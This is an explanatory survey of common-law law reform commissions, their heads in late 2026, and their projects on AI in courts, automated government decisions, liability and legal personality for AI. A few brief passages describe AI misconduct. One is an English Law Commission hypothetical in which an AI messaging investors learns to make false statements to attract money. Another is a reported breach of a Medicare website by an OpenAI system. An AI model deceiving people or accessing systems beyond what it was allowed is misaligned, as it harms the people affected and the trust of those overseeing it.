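# Heads of common-law law reform commissions and their work on AI

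## What law reform commissions do and who leads them

A law reform commission is a public body that reviews the law of a country, state or province and recommends changes to it. It does not make law itself, and government or parliament may accept or ignore its recommendations. Common-law jurisdictions with commissions include Australia (both federally and in the state of Victoria), New Zealand, England and Wales, Scotland, Ontario, Hong Kong, India, Ireland and South Africa. The commissions differ a good deal in who leads them and who chooses their subjects. Both differences affect whether and when a commission takes up new subjects such as artificial intelligence (AI) or automated decision-making (ADM), which is the use of digital technology, with or without AI, to make decisions or help make them.

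In a common-law system, judges make much of the law, but they can rule only on the cases brought to them. Statutes accumulate too, and ministries tend to legislate for whatever is urgent. A standing commission has the job of looking after the law as a whole. The British Parliament created two with the Law Commissions Act 1965. The Scottish Law Commission (2026) describes its task as reviewing Scots law "with a view to its systematic development and modernisation". The Law Commission, which covers England and Wales, aims at law that is "fair, modern, simple and cost effective", according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Appointment of a new Chairman of the Law Commission*. South Africa legislated for a commission in 1973 and Ireland in 1975, and Hong Kong set one up in January 1980. Some of the work is routine, such as codifying the law and consolidating old statutes, which the Government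 of Ireland's *Government announces appointment of President of the Law Reform Commission* lists among the Irish commission's duties.

### From reference to government response

A project often begins with a reference, which is a formal request, usually from a minister, for the commission to study a subject. Terms of reference set the study's questions and limits. Staff lawyers research the existing law and talk to the people who work with it, and the commission publishes a consultation paper asking the public for views. That paper often contains provisional proposals, which the commission may change or drop after reading the replies. The commission then publishes its settled recommendations in a final report.

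Commissions use different names for their papers, which can mislead. New Zealand's commission publishes "issues papers". The South African Law Reform Commission (2026) invited written submissions by 31 March 2026 on a batch of "discussion papers" about criminal procedure, so these serve as consultation papers. The Law Commission of England and Wales used "discussion paper" in 2025 for a paper that raises issues without proposing any reform.

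In 2026 New Zealand had a project at almost every stage of this process. In February, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's newsletter *Te Aka Kōrero No.31* (2026), staff were still scoping a review of the law on mentally impaired defendants and had not yet published its terms of reference. A review of company directors' duties had received its terms in August 2025 and was moving towards an issues paper. The hate crime team had spent several months testing draft proposals with judges, law societies and other experts. By July, according to the New Zealand Law Commission's *Te Aka Kōrero No.33* (2026), the hate crime report was with the Minister of Justice and had to go before Parliament within 20 working days, after which the commission would publish it. A minister therefore cannot keep a report from the public, but is not obliged to act on it.

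Many projects stall when the government responds. In September 2025 New Zealand ministers responded to a report on preventive detention. They agreed that the law was likely to benefit from a single framework, but said the recommendations needed further policy work, which they would have to balance against other priorities. On 23 February 2026 they thanked the commission for its report on protections for transgender and non-binary people and people with innate variations of sex characteristics, and said that taking it forward was "not a priority at this time". Ministers did not reject either report outright. The next day Paul Goldsmith, the minister responsible for the commission, presented another of its reports to Parliament, on adult decision-making capacity, with 175 recommendations.

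A shelved report can still have some effect. The New Zealand Law Commission counted mentions of its work in 100 senior court judgments in 2025, and citations of 182 of its publications in more than 1,000 judgments since 2012. Five senior court decisions cited the preventive detention report within a year of its publication. In February 2026 Commissioner Claudia Geiringer argued for the report's recommendations before a parliamentary committee considering the Supreme Court's finding that substantial parts of the existing regime breach the Bill of Rights Act. The counts are the commission's own, and a judge may cite a report for its account of the present law without endorsing the reform it recommends.

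### How a subject gets onto the agenda

Hong Kong's commission depends on the Secretary for Justice or the Chief Justice to refer topics to it, according to the Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong 2005*. Similarly, under the Australian Law Reform Commission Act 1996, Australia's federal commission may suggest a subject but cannot open an inquiry unless the Attorney-General refers the matter to it.

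India's commission is tied even more closely to the government because no statute establishes it. The central government sets up each commission by notification, with definite terms of reference, according to the legal news site Bar and Bench (2025). The current commission, the 23rd, must identify obsolete laws to repeal or amend and look for ways to improve access to justice and judicial administration.

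Elsewhere a commission proposes a programme of work and a minister approves it. Both British commissions work this way under the 1965 Act, and they also advise government departments on request. Ireland's 1975 Act has a similar scheme. The South African justice minister approves the programme of matters that the country's Law Reform Commission investigates. The South African Government announced that the minister, Mmamoloko Kubayi, had also added five lawyers to the advisory committee for the commission's criminal justice review, alongside eight members who had joined in December 2023.

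Other commissions have more room to choose their own projects. Victoria's takes its large projects from the state Attorney-General, but its founding act of 2000 lets it look into relatively minor legal issues of general community concern on its own initiative. New Zealand's can start studies itself under the Law Commission Act 1985, although much of its work comes from ministers, who in 2026 asked for a review of automated decision-making in government.

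Ontario's commission sets its own priorities. Its plan for 2026–2028 favours short, timely projects, particularly ones that respond to changing technology and threats to the rule of law, according to Law Times' *Ontario Law Commission to concentrate on law reform, public education*. However, the provincial Ministry of the Attorney General appoints one member of the board, which also includes a judge, two law deans and several practising lawyers, according to the Law Commission of Ontario's *The People Behind the LCO*.

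A commission that chooses its own subjects can start work before any minister has noticed a problem, but it may deliver its report to a government that never asked for it. A commission working on a reference at least knows that someone in office wanted an answer when the reference was made, though that interest may not last.

### What a head can do alone

The head of a commission is its chair, chairperson or president. In England and Wales, according to the Law Commission's *Our structure*, the chair is the commission's main public face, leads the commissioners and represents their views to ministers. The chair also leads particular projects and oversees the consolidation and repeal of old statutes. So a head can give speeches, press ministers to refer a topic to the commission or act on a report, and shape a project, but the commission as a whole makes the recommendations.

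In Victoria, small groups of commissioners handle individual projects, but according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Our commissioners*, all commissioners take part in deciding what the reports recommend. In England and Wales, the chair works with four other commissioners, each responsible for a field: criminal law, public and Welsh law, commercial and common law, or property, family and trust law. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Hon Justice Mordecai Bromberg* credits its president with leading six inquiries, on subjects from financial services legislation to surrogacy, but the recommendations in their final reports are the commission's.

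Judith Collins, the new president of New Zealand's law commission, gave her own opinions on how to run it in the July 2026 newsletter. Drawing on her years as a minister who had sent subjects to the commission, she wrote that its work is best received when ministers refer matters that are "less, rather than more, political". She also raised, as possibilities to explore, taking on smaller projects with AI tools to help staff complete them and doing some work for Pacific neighbours. The commission had recommended none of this to Parliament.

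Two of the commissions do not fit this description well. In Ontario the head chairs a board of governors, while Nye Thomas, the executive director since 2015, is responsible for producing the commission's advice. He is probably the first person to associate with an Ontario report. In Hong Kong the Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, chairs the commission. He can refer a subject to it, preside over its study and then sit in the government that receives the result. When Lam speaks about an area of law, it takes some care to tell whether he is giving the government's policy or the commission's view.

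### The heads in December 2026

Governments appoint most commission heads for fixed terms. The Lord Chancellor, who is also the UK's justice secretary, chooses the chair for England and Wales, and South Africa's president chooses the chairperson there. The Irish government makes appointments on the Attorney General's advice, according to StateBoards.ie's *Law Reform Commission*, an official register of public boards. The Australian Government's directory lists the exact dates of Bromberg's term. Hong Kong is the exception because whoever is Secretary for Justice also chairs the commission. The encyclopedia article *Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong* dates Lam's tenure from 1 July 2022.

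Sir Peter Fraser became chair of the Law Commission of England and Wales on 1 December 2023, for a three-year term that ended on 30 November 2026. An organisation chart that the Law Commission (2026) updated on 24 August still listed him as chair. On 18 November, EconoTimes' *High Court Judge Sir Edward Pepperall to Lead England and Wales Law* (2026) reported the appointment of his successor, who starts on 1 January 2027. The announced terms leave a one-month gap. Extending Fraser's term would close it and seems the likeliest arrangement, but neither appointment announcement mentions an extension. Scotland had a longer gap earlier in the year. Lady Paton retired as chair on 31 December 2025, and Lord Sandison's term began more than four months later.

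Mark Hickford, a former law dean and government lawyer, was interim president of the New Zealand Law Commission before Collins. The commission's *Our people* lists his term as six months from 3 November 2025, and its February newsletter said he was expected to stay until Collins arrived. She started on 1 June, and he remains a commissioner.

Anthony North was appointed chair of the Victorian Law Reform Commission in mid-2019. Musgrave (2019), in *Victorian Law Reform Commission under new leadership*, reported the appointment on 31 July, and the commission's *Former commissioners* lists Bruce Gardner as acting chair until August. Appointments there last four years, so two consecutive terms would take North to about August 2027. The commission's *Our Chairperson* records that he was away from January 2024 to March 2025 to serve on the Yoorrook Justice Commission, Victoria's inquiry into injustices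 against Aboriginal people.

The current heads in Ireland and South Africa are easier to identify. Frank Clarke's term runs into 2027, and the Irish Law Reform Commission lists him as president on a page that includes a commissioner who started in April 2026. In South Africa, Jody Kollapen received a five-year appointment in 2018, and the South African Law Reform Commission (2024) lists Chris Jafta as chairperson from January 2024. The Law Commission of Ontario's *The LCO Bids Farewell to Chair Raj Anand and Welcomes New Chair* (2026) announced that Neha Chugh had become chair of the board in May.

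**Heads of law reform commissions, December 2026**

| Commission | Head and title | Start | End of term | Background | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia (federal) | Mordecai (Mordy) Bromberg, President | 10 July 2023 | 9 July 2028 | Serving judge | Australian Government |
| Victoria | Anthony North, Chair | August 2019 | About August 2027 (inferred) | Retired judge | Victorian Law Reform Commission |
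| New Zealand | Judith Collins, President | 1 June 2026 | No date given | Former politician and minister | New Zealand Law Commission |
| England and Wales | Peter Fraser, Chair | 1 December 2023 | 30 November 2026; December unconfirmed | Serving judge | Judiciary of England and Wales |
| England and Wales (incoming) | Edward Pepperall, Chair | 1 January 2027 | End of 2029 | Serving judge | EconoTimes |
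| Scotland | Lord Sandison, Chair | 5 May 2026 | 4 May 2031 | Serving judge | Scottish Law Commission |
| Ontario | Neha Chugh, Chair of the Board | 22 May 2026 | No date given | Practising defence lawyer | Law Commission of Ontario |
| Hong Kong | Paul Lam, Chairman | 1 July 2022 | None; comes with ministerial office | Serving minister | *Law Reform Commission of Hong Kong* |
| India | Dinesh Maheshwari, Chairperson | 15 April 2025 | 31 August 2027 | Retired judge | Bar and Bench |
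| Ireland | Frank Clarke, President | 12 July 2022 | 12 July 2027 | Retired judge | StateBoards.ie |
| South Africa | Chris Jafta, Chairperson | 11 January 2024 | January 2029 | Retired judge | South African Law Reform Commission |

Most of the listed heads are judges, and in England and Wales the chair must be a judge of the High Court or the Court of Appeal. A serving judge can lead a commission part-time. Lord Sandison spends half his time on the role and receives his judicial salary with no extra pay, while Bromberg still sits part-time in the Federal Court. Serving judges also have a reason to be guarded in public, since a question they discuss as head of a commission may come before them in court.

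Collins has no such constraint. She spent 24 years in Parliament and held 18 ministerial portfolios, including Justice and Digitising Government, and was once the minister responsible for the commission she now leads. That experience gives her an unusually good sense of what a minister will act on. She may also end up reviewing policies she helped make, and the ADM project, on how government departments use technology to make decisions about people, is close to her old work.

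## Australia and New Zealand: AI in courts and in government decisions

Victoria's commission has finished an inquiry into AI in the state's courts, and New Zealand's has begun one into how government agencies use software to make decisions. Australia's federal commission has worked on neither subject, although its president, Mordecai Bromberg, thinks regulating AI is the largest law reform task the country faces.

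### Victoria's courts

On 8 May 2024 Jaclyn Symes, then Victoria's Attorney-General, asked the Victorian Law Reform Commission for principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals, and for any opportunities to reform legislation. Jennifer Coate, the acting chair, led the inquiry until Anthony North returned in April 2025. She gave every commissioner a part in its decisions, according to the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria’s Courts and Tribunals*. The commission published a consultation paper on 16 October 2024, received 29 submissions and consulted courts, lawyers, community legal centres and Microsoft, among others. Its final report, with 30 recommendations, went before Parliament on 3 February 2026. The inquiry was the first into AI in courts by an Australian law reform body, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Victorian Law Reform Commission releases Australia’s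 first inquiry into AI use* (2026), an announcement from a research centre on automated decision-making.

Lawyers had taken up AI faster than the courts. Over a third of Victorian lawyers use it, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's media release *VLRC recommends guidelines for the safe use of AI in Victoria’s courts*. That figure probably comes from the legal regulator's 2025 census, which sampled 1,887 holders of practising certificates, so it is likely to be low by now. The courts and the Victorian Civil and Administrative Tribunal (VCAT) had only a few pilots under way, for uses including transcription, legal research and removing distressing images so that court staff did not have to see them. North said that AI could make courts more efficient and widen access to justice, but he also pointed to a growing number of cases in which people had filed inaccurate or invented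 material.

The reference had invited proposals for legislation, but the commission decided against making any because the technology and the courts' use of it are still changing. A statute drafted around the tools of 2025 could date quickly, whereas a court can revise its own guidelines in weeks. Judicial independence also favours guidelines, since judges can write them without the government telling them how to work. The commission supported national AI regulation on condition that any reform left judges independent.

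The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recommendations* centre on eight principles intended to maintain public trust. Every Victorian court and VCAT would apply them when deciding how to use AI. Courts would also have to consult the people a tool is likely to affect before introducing it, and Court Services Victoria, which runs the courts' administration, would publish an inventory of AI tools every year. If AI made or materially influenced a decision that significantly affected someone's rights, the court would have to tell that person and explain clearly how it reached the decision. A human would oversee such decisions, more or less closely depending on the context.

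The commission wanted all of Victoria's courts and VCAT to adopt an expanded version of the Supreme Court of Victoria's existing guidelines for lawyers and litigants, covering criminal as well as civil cases and witnesses as well as parties. People could use generative AI to prepare their submissions, but they would have to check the facts and references, and could not use another generative AI tool to do so. Anyone making a witness statement or character reference would have to confirm that it was accurate and represented their own view. The commission also suggested that Victoria's Chief Justice work with counterparts elsewhere in Australia towards a consistent national approach.

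The commission was stricter about judges' use of AI. It recommended that guidelines for judicial officers "should prohibit the use of AI for judicial decision-making". It also recommended that the guidelines clarify that this prohibition is "not intended to encompass supportive uses of AI". The commission cited risks to judicial independence and to confidence in the justice system, and North said that the ban would support public trust.

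The ban is firmly worded but has a weak legal basis, because it would exist only in guidelines that the commission asked the Chief Justice to "consider developing". The boundary between supporting a decision and making one is also unclear. A judge who lets a tool transcribe a hearing has delegated nothing important. Summarising looks like a supportive use too, but if a judge relies on a tool's summary of 3,000 pages of evidence, they may never see the page that would have changed the result. The duty to notify people when AI has "materially influenced" a decision suggests that the commission expected some influence of this kind.

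The definition of AI adds to the difficulty. The commission adopted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition, which covers older programs that apply fixed if-then rules as well as systems that learn from data. A simple rule-based calculator could therefore fall under the ban if a judge used it to settle an issue. Representatives of the Victorian Bar told the commission that the definition was "too complex and manifold for general use". The commission kept it but added narrower terms and recommended that the court guidelines distinguish public AI tools from closed ones.

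Legislation seems most likely to follow in evidence law. The commission recommended that a court-led group of experts monitor whether Victoria's Evidence Act 2008 can deal with emerging AI-related problems and report every year to the Chief Justice. A court might have to decide, for instance, whether a recording is a deepfake, or how a party can challenge the output of a program that nobody can cross-examine. The reports would at least give the government early notice of such problems, although the Chief Justice can't amend the Act.

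### Bromberg's case for a wider inquiry

Victoria's inquiry dealt with one institution's use of AI, whereas Bromberg wants a review of almost the whole of the law. He set out his views in a speech to practising lawyers at the Australian Law Forum on 14 August 2025. They were his own, since his commission had made no recommendations on the subject. Bromberg (2025), in *The Challenge of AI for Law Reform and the Legal Profession*, called the regulation of AI "the largest and most complex law reform exercise that currently confronts Australia".

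He argued that every law in some way regulates human behaviour, and that because AI can influence behaviour on an unprecedented scale, it will probably affect most laws. He rejected the view that AI is just another product that existing product liability law can cover. He borrowed the broadcaster Waleed Aly's point that developers train AI systems and then leave them to direct themselves, and said this autonomy creates new risks. He expected people to buy things mainly through AI and to get their news mainly from it, which would spread those risks widely.

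Bromberg proposed that reformers first identify the harms AI may cause, then go through the statute book and much of the common law to see which of those harms the law already addresses and how well. For each gap they found, they would decide whether to prevent the harm in advance, as the law does with hazardous chemicals and medicines, compensate people afterwards, or do both. He expected responsibility to be hard to assign, because a distributor and then a user may each adapt an AI product after its developer has released it. Proof would also be difficult, because it is often unclear how a system reached its output.

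He thought this work was missing from the public debate. He argued that whether Australia should pass a single AI Act or amend its existing laws is mostly a question of form. In his view, nobody can sensibly decide on "light touch" regulation before knowing what the harms are and how existing law deals with them. He also dismissed the claim that AI is unstoppable and therefore impossible to regulate.

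Bromberg explained persuasively how to find gaps in the law, but his method would be slow to fill them. Reviewing most of the statute book would take years, and the technology would change during that time. The Victorian commission faced the same problem on a much smaller subject and chose rules that the courts could easily revise. Bromberg did not say how his larger review would keep up with the technology, or what protections should apply in the meantime.

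The rest of the speech was about lawyers' jobs. Bromberg expected AI to make lawyers more productive and accepted that there might be fewer of them, but doubted forecasts that tens of thousands would lose their work. He said AI is good at organising what is known, which is enough when the law is settled. But clients usually pay for advice when the law is unclear, and a lawyer must then predict what a court will do, which he thought takes wisdom gained from human experience. He also stressed the trust between lawyers and their clients, and between judges and reputable counsel. His point about trust is stronger than his point about wisdom, which depends on a forecast of what AI will be unable to do. He gave little evidence for that forecast, and similar ones have dated quickly.

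Michelle Rowland, the federal Attorney-General, spoke at the same forum. Neilson (2025), in *AI regulation and innovation go ‘hand in hand’, Attorney-General says*, reported her as saying that confidence in generative AI starts with regulation that promotes innovation. Bromberg's commission, the Australian Law Reform Commission, would need a reference from her to open an AI inquiry, and it has announced none since the forum. In April 2026 it said that its next subject would be donor gametes (donated eggs and sperm). By July it had two inquiries left, on surrogacy and human tissue, and its surrogacy report was tabled in November. It also received a substantial funding increase in the May budget, so a lack of capacity does not seem to be the main obstacle to an AI inquiry.

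Ministers have instead handled AI themselves. Bromberg had denied that AI belongs on the same continuum as earlier technology, but in April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence Government response* (2026) likened it to electricity and the internet, and treated existing laws as the foundation for dealing with its risks. Parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that the committee had finished, with more than 40 recommendations. The committee is very unlikely to have audited the statute book in those three months. Earlier in November, the government had announced an AI safety regulator after an OpenAI system breached a Medicare statistics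 website, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026).

### Automated decisions in Australian federal agencies

The federal government has also handled automated decision-making (ADM) itself. This work goes back to Robodebt, an automated scheme that pursued welfare recipients for debts, many of which they did not owe. A royal commission condemned the scheme in July 2023. It recommended that the government "consider" a consistent legal framework for ADM, along with a new or expanded agency to audit automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The government accepted the recommendation, but this committed it only to considering legislation.

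The job of reforming automated decision-making went to the Attorney-General's Department after a wider government consultation on AI in September 2024, according to *Automated Decision-Making*, a submission to the department. The department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records that it consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, mainly on transparency and safeguards. Brookes reported in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform* that experts thought the plan lacked ambition and some necessary groundwork.

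The Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, published on 20 July 2026, listed a framework for automated decision-making in federal agencies as still to be developed and put Rowland in charge of it. The document set no deadline and left open whether the framework would be an Act of Parliament. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, spoke of a clear code of practice for the whole public service, according to The Nightly's *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*. A code could improve practice a good deal, but unless legislation backs it, a person who receives a wrong decision may have no way to enforce the code.

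Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill on automated government decisions on 7 September. According to *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, the bill would require agencies to assess the risks of automation, explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep a human accountable. It would also generally stop agencies from automating decisions that call for discretion. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support.

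The best evidence in Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) is a recent case from aged care. She said an algorithm had the final say on funding for most of a year, and no human could override its mistakes. The government changed this under pressure from the Senate, but by her account staff can now correct only results that are "clearly incorrect", and only in aged care. She also cited a survey in which more than 80 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with automated government decisions, but this is weaker evidence because the respondents came from her own electorate. Her bill would apply the same rules to every agency, so reformers would not have to fix one system at a time.

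### New Zealand's review

On 21 April 2026 the New Zealand Law Commission announced that Paul Goldsmith, the Minister of Justice, had asked it to review the legal issues in the government's use of automated decision-making (ADM). The commission explained in *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) that the country had no overarching law, standards or guidance on how agencies can use ADM lawfully and consistently.

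Mark Hickford, then the commission's president, said agencies tended to deal with the legal risks separately. Some might adopt ADM badly and expose the Crown to liability, while others might avoid useful tools because they were unsure what the law allowed. He wanted a framework that would give agencies more confidence to invest in ADM while keeping decisions "lawful, transparent and fair". His statement is mostly about agencies' difficulties, whereas the terms of reference, which the commission published after 1 July, give more prominence to public trust and the fair exercise of public powers.

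They define automated decision-making broadly, to include software that makes a final decision and software that recommends an option to an official, scores a person or sorts applications into a queue. A "decision" can be an action, an omission or any other use of public power. The technology can range from fixed rules to agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of steps with little supervision. The New Zealand Law Commission adds that this broad definition only sets the scope of its study, and that different systems may need different safeguards.

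The commission must consider whether ADM needs authority from Parliament and whether the country should have a separate legal framework for it. It will examine how administrative law, human rights law, the Privacy Act 2020 and the Official Information Act 1982 already apply, and whether guidance could fill any gaps without new legislation. It must also consider te Tiriti o Waitangi, the 1840 treaty between Māori and the Crown, and the effects of ADM on Māori, including who controls data about them. The commission will not review the regulation of AI in general or rule on whether particular uses of ADM are legal.

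The New Zealand Law Commission has not yet published an issues paper. It plans to consult the public in 2027 and report to the minister by mid-2028. Its record suggests a reasonable chance that the government will act on the report. *Te Aka Kōrero No.32* (2026), published by the commission, put the implementation score for its reports and advice at 71 per cent for the decade to 2024/25, though this is the commission's own measure and good reports can wait years for time in Parliament.

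Judith Collins took over in June, when the project was still at the scoping stage. In a July message, she suggested that AI tools could help staff, but she didn't specify which tasks she would give to AI or say how the law of automated decision-making should change. Bromberg's commission, the Australian Law Reform Commission, has already specified tasks for its own staff. Its *AI Transparency Statement* allows them to use Microsoft's Copilot assistant for routine office work, but not for legal analysis, drafting or recommendations.

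### One benefit decision

A hypothetical case illustrates what the New Zealand review has to settle. A woman who works irregular hours applies for a benefit. The agency's software gathers her income records, gives her claim a high risk score and recommends refusal. A case officer with forty files to clear that afternoon accepts the recommendation.

Someone must have the legal power to refuse a claim. If the relevant Act gives that power to an official, the official's approval of a refusal proposed by software may be enough to satisfy the Act. If the agency removes the official and lets the software refuse claims alone, it is less clear that anyone with legal authority has made a decision. A chapter in *Money, Power, and AI* (2023), a book on automation in banking and government, warns that agencies may need express authority from the legislature to use automated decision-making. The New Zealand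 Law Commission has to decide whether the country should require such authority and, if so, how Parliament should grant it. One general provision would be quicker to pass, but amending each Act separately would make Parliament consider whether automation suits each power.

The officer's involvement could also deprive the woman of protection. Since 5 February 2026, Britain has had safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, as Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. People can obtain information about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene and contest the result. These rights do not apply where a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI materially influenced the outcome, so in Britain the woman's rights would depend on whether a hurried approval counts as meaningful involvement. New Zealand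 could avoid that argument by covering recommendations as well, but the duties would then apply to a great many minor uses of software.

What the software did also matters. If it added up her income and compared the total with a legal limit, the agency could find a mistake by checking the sum. If it had learned from past cases that people with irregular hours are more often overpaid, her score might reflect other people's conduct more than her own, and the agency might be unable to explain it. If the pattern also correlated with ethnicity, she might have a discrimination claim, but she would need access to the agency's data to prove it. A rule requiring agencies to test such systems for bias before using them would help her more than a right to sue afterwards.

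The applicant may not know that there was a score. The Privacy Act and the Official Information Act let people ask for information, but they have to know what to ask for. Requiring the refusal letter to mention the software would cost little and make her other rights easier to use. She would also need a reviewer who could examine how the score was produced, since a second officer who consulted the same software would probably reach the same answer.

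If the software had instead only moved her claim to the bottom of the queue, she would have had a long, unexplained wait and no refusal to appeal. The commission's definition covers this case because it includes sorting and omissions, but most safeguards for automated decisions are designed for cases where there is a decision to contest. The commission could recommend that agencies monitor how long different groups wait and put a person in charge of correcting the order of the queue.

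## England and Wales and Ontario: liability for AI and AI in criminal justice

The Law Commission of England and Wales has focused on people whom AI may injure. In a discussion paper of 31 July 2025, it asked whether anyone would be legally responsible for the harm. In October 2026, it provisionally proposed that software companies should pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if the companies were not at fault. Ontario's commission published its final report on AI in criminal justice the same month. It wants legislation to prevent harms such as wrongful arrests and unfair trials.

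### Harm with nobody to sue

An AI system is not a legal person in English law, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. Anyone it harms has to find a responsible person or company. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) is about the "liability gaps" that open when there is none. The commission, then chaired by Peter Fraser, said the paper was meant to raise awareness of the legal issues and encourage discussion of them. It also hoped to identify the areas most in need of reform. It had already worked on two narrower AI subjects in 2022: automated vehicles, in a joint report with the Scottish Law Commission, and deepfakes, in a report on intimate image abuse.

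Causation is the first difficulty. In negligence, a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach of duty, and that it was reasonably foreseeable. The commission imagined a domestic robot that injures an infant while cleaning. Its makers had tested it thoroughly, and nobody can discover whether it misidentified the child as rubbish or calculated that the house would stay cleaner if the child could not make a mess. The makers might argue that they could not have foreseen the injury. The commission doubted that this argument would succeed, because even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the law does not require that the makers could have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. It wrote that with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected". The makers' better defence is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty.

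The Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies where AI forms part of a physical product, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, a law firm's summary of a draft statement on AI and English private law. The child might therefore have a claim under that Act without proving that anyone was careless, so the robot is not the best example of a gap.

A longer supply chain creates more doubt about who is liable. A hospital may use a diagnostic tool that one company built on a second company's model, with training data that a third company prepared. The hospital owes its patient a duty of care, but may have used the tool exactly as intended. The company that prepared the data may have had more influence over a wrong diagnosis, but it is unclear whether it owes the patient any duty. Courts have dealt with the liability of distant manufacturers since *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), so they may well find an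 answer. In the meantime, companies can settle much of this by contract. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, says that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems.

Criminal law has a further problem, since most offences require a guilty state of mind. The commission described a company that lets an AI system write to investors without anyone checking the messages. The system learns that false statements attract more money and starts making them. Under the Financial Services Act 2012, the company commits an offence only if it knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. Its staff may not have known. A company can also be liable for some offences committed by people associated with it, but here no person has committed one.

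Opacity makes many of these cases harder to prove. Developers guard the details of their models as trade secrets, and even experts with full access often cannot explain a particular output. Claimants may have to pay for expert evidence and then find that their expert cannot get the data. In public law, an official who decides an application for a spousal visa must consider the couple's relationship and ignore the applicant's hair colour. A court can ask the official for reasons, but it may have no reliable way to find out whether a model gave weight to hair colour. Nobody can read a person's reasons from their neurons either, and the commission noted that some commentators therefore see a double standard. But an official who lies about their reasons risks punishment.

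People who rely on AI have their own duties. A lawyer can and must check that a case exists before citing it. A doctor's duty is harder to define. If a system that reads scans better than most specialists reports a tumour, a doctor who overrules it may be negligent if the system was right, but a doctor who always follows it is hardly exercising judgement. According to CMS, a professional may also breach their duty by not using AI if a reasonable colleague would have used it.

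Training data raises questions of copyright, privacy and discrimination. Developers may be unable to get informed consent to use personal data if they cannot explain what a model will do with it. As an example of discrimination, the commission cited an American algorithm that used past healthcare spending to estimate how much care patients needed. Black patients were sicker than white patients on whom the same amount had been spent, so the algorithm missed many very sick Black patients. The algorithm was simple enough for people to find and correct the error, which may not be possible with a modern AI system.

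The commission did not assume that every liability gap needs filling. People already suffer harm for which nobody is liable, and the law accepts this where no one did anything wrong. For each gap, reformers have to ask whether it is acceptable for nobody to be liable, given the reasons for imposing liability.

### Legal personality for AI

The paper ended with the option of granting some AI systems legal personality, which the commission called "potentially radical". Such a system might own property and make contracts, and people it harmed could sue it directly. The commission raised this option for discussion but did not propose it.

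Legal personality for AI systems would have precedents, since companies, some Indian temples and a river in New Zealand are already legal persons. Different kinds of legal person can have different rights and duties, so an AI system would not need the rights of a human being. The European Parliament raised the question for robots in 2017 but took it no further, and a group of experts called the idea ethically and legally inappropriate in an open letter.

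The commission gave three reasons for granting AI systems legal personality. It could fill liability gaps, because there would always be a defendant. It could encourage innovation by separating developers from liability for their systems. It might also encourage AI systems to develop safely, since they would have a reason to avoid liability. However, developers could use the systems as "liability shields", and giving a system its own money to pay damages would be complicated.

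The argument about innovation and the argument about shields rest on the same effect, which is that the victim has to recover from the system whatever liability the developer escapes. A judgment against a system with no assets is worthless. The law could make owners fund or insure their systems, but it could just as easily make them insure against their own liability, without creating a new kind of legal person. The argument about safety depends on AI systems responding to the threat of damages as company directors do, and the commission did not explain why they would.

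Giving AI systems legal personality would also require many design decisions. A spam filter plainly should not qualify, but an agent that carries out long tasks alone might. Theorists have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as tests, but awareness and intentionality are very hard to measure. Owners might have limited liability, as shareholders do, in return for registering the system and filing accounts. Courts would need a standard of care for a system that is better than a human professional at some tasks and worse at others, and a way to punish it for a crime.

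The commission thought it unclear whether any system was advanced enough to justify legal personality. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, the group of legal experts whose draft statement CMS summarised, also began from the premise that AI has no legal personality, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. The case for granting it is weak while nearly every system has an identifiable company responsible for it. The case would be much stronger if systems began to operate and earn money with no owner that a court could find.

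### Strict liability for software

The commission has since taken the more conventional route of making companies liable. It launched a review of product liability on the same day as the discussion paper, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Solène Rowan is the lead commissioner. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) asked whether the legal definition of a "product" should include software. The commission provisionally concluded that it should in a consultation paper of 8 October 2026.

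The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability, so claimants do not have to prove fault. They must prove that a product was defective, meaning less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused personal injury or certain kinds of property damage. Parliament wanted to help consumers who know far less than the manufacturer about how a product works. The Law Commission's *Product liability* says that there are few reported cases under the Act, and that these suggest defect and causation can be very hard to prove when the product is technically complex.

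Suppose a man buys an overseas developer's AI program through an online marketplace and downloads it to control his treadmill. The program sets the speed based on the runner's heart rate. While his flatmate is running, the belt suddenly accelerates and she breaks her wrist.

The flatmate had no contract with anyone, so at present she would probably have to sue the developer in negligence. If the developer had tested the program properly, she would lose. The 1987 Act might not help her, because it is unclear whether the Act covers software supplied without a physical product. But if the manufacturer had sold the treadmill with the same program installed, she could have claimed under the Act for the same injury. There seems to be no good reason to treat the two cases differently.

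Under the proposals, the program would be a product, and a download would count as supplying it. She would not have to show that the developer was careless. Suing a foreign company is slow and expensive, so she might gain even more from the new categories of defendant, which include online marketplaces, the UK authorised representatives of overseas firms, and fulfilment service providers, which typically store and dispatch goods for other sellers.

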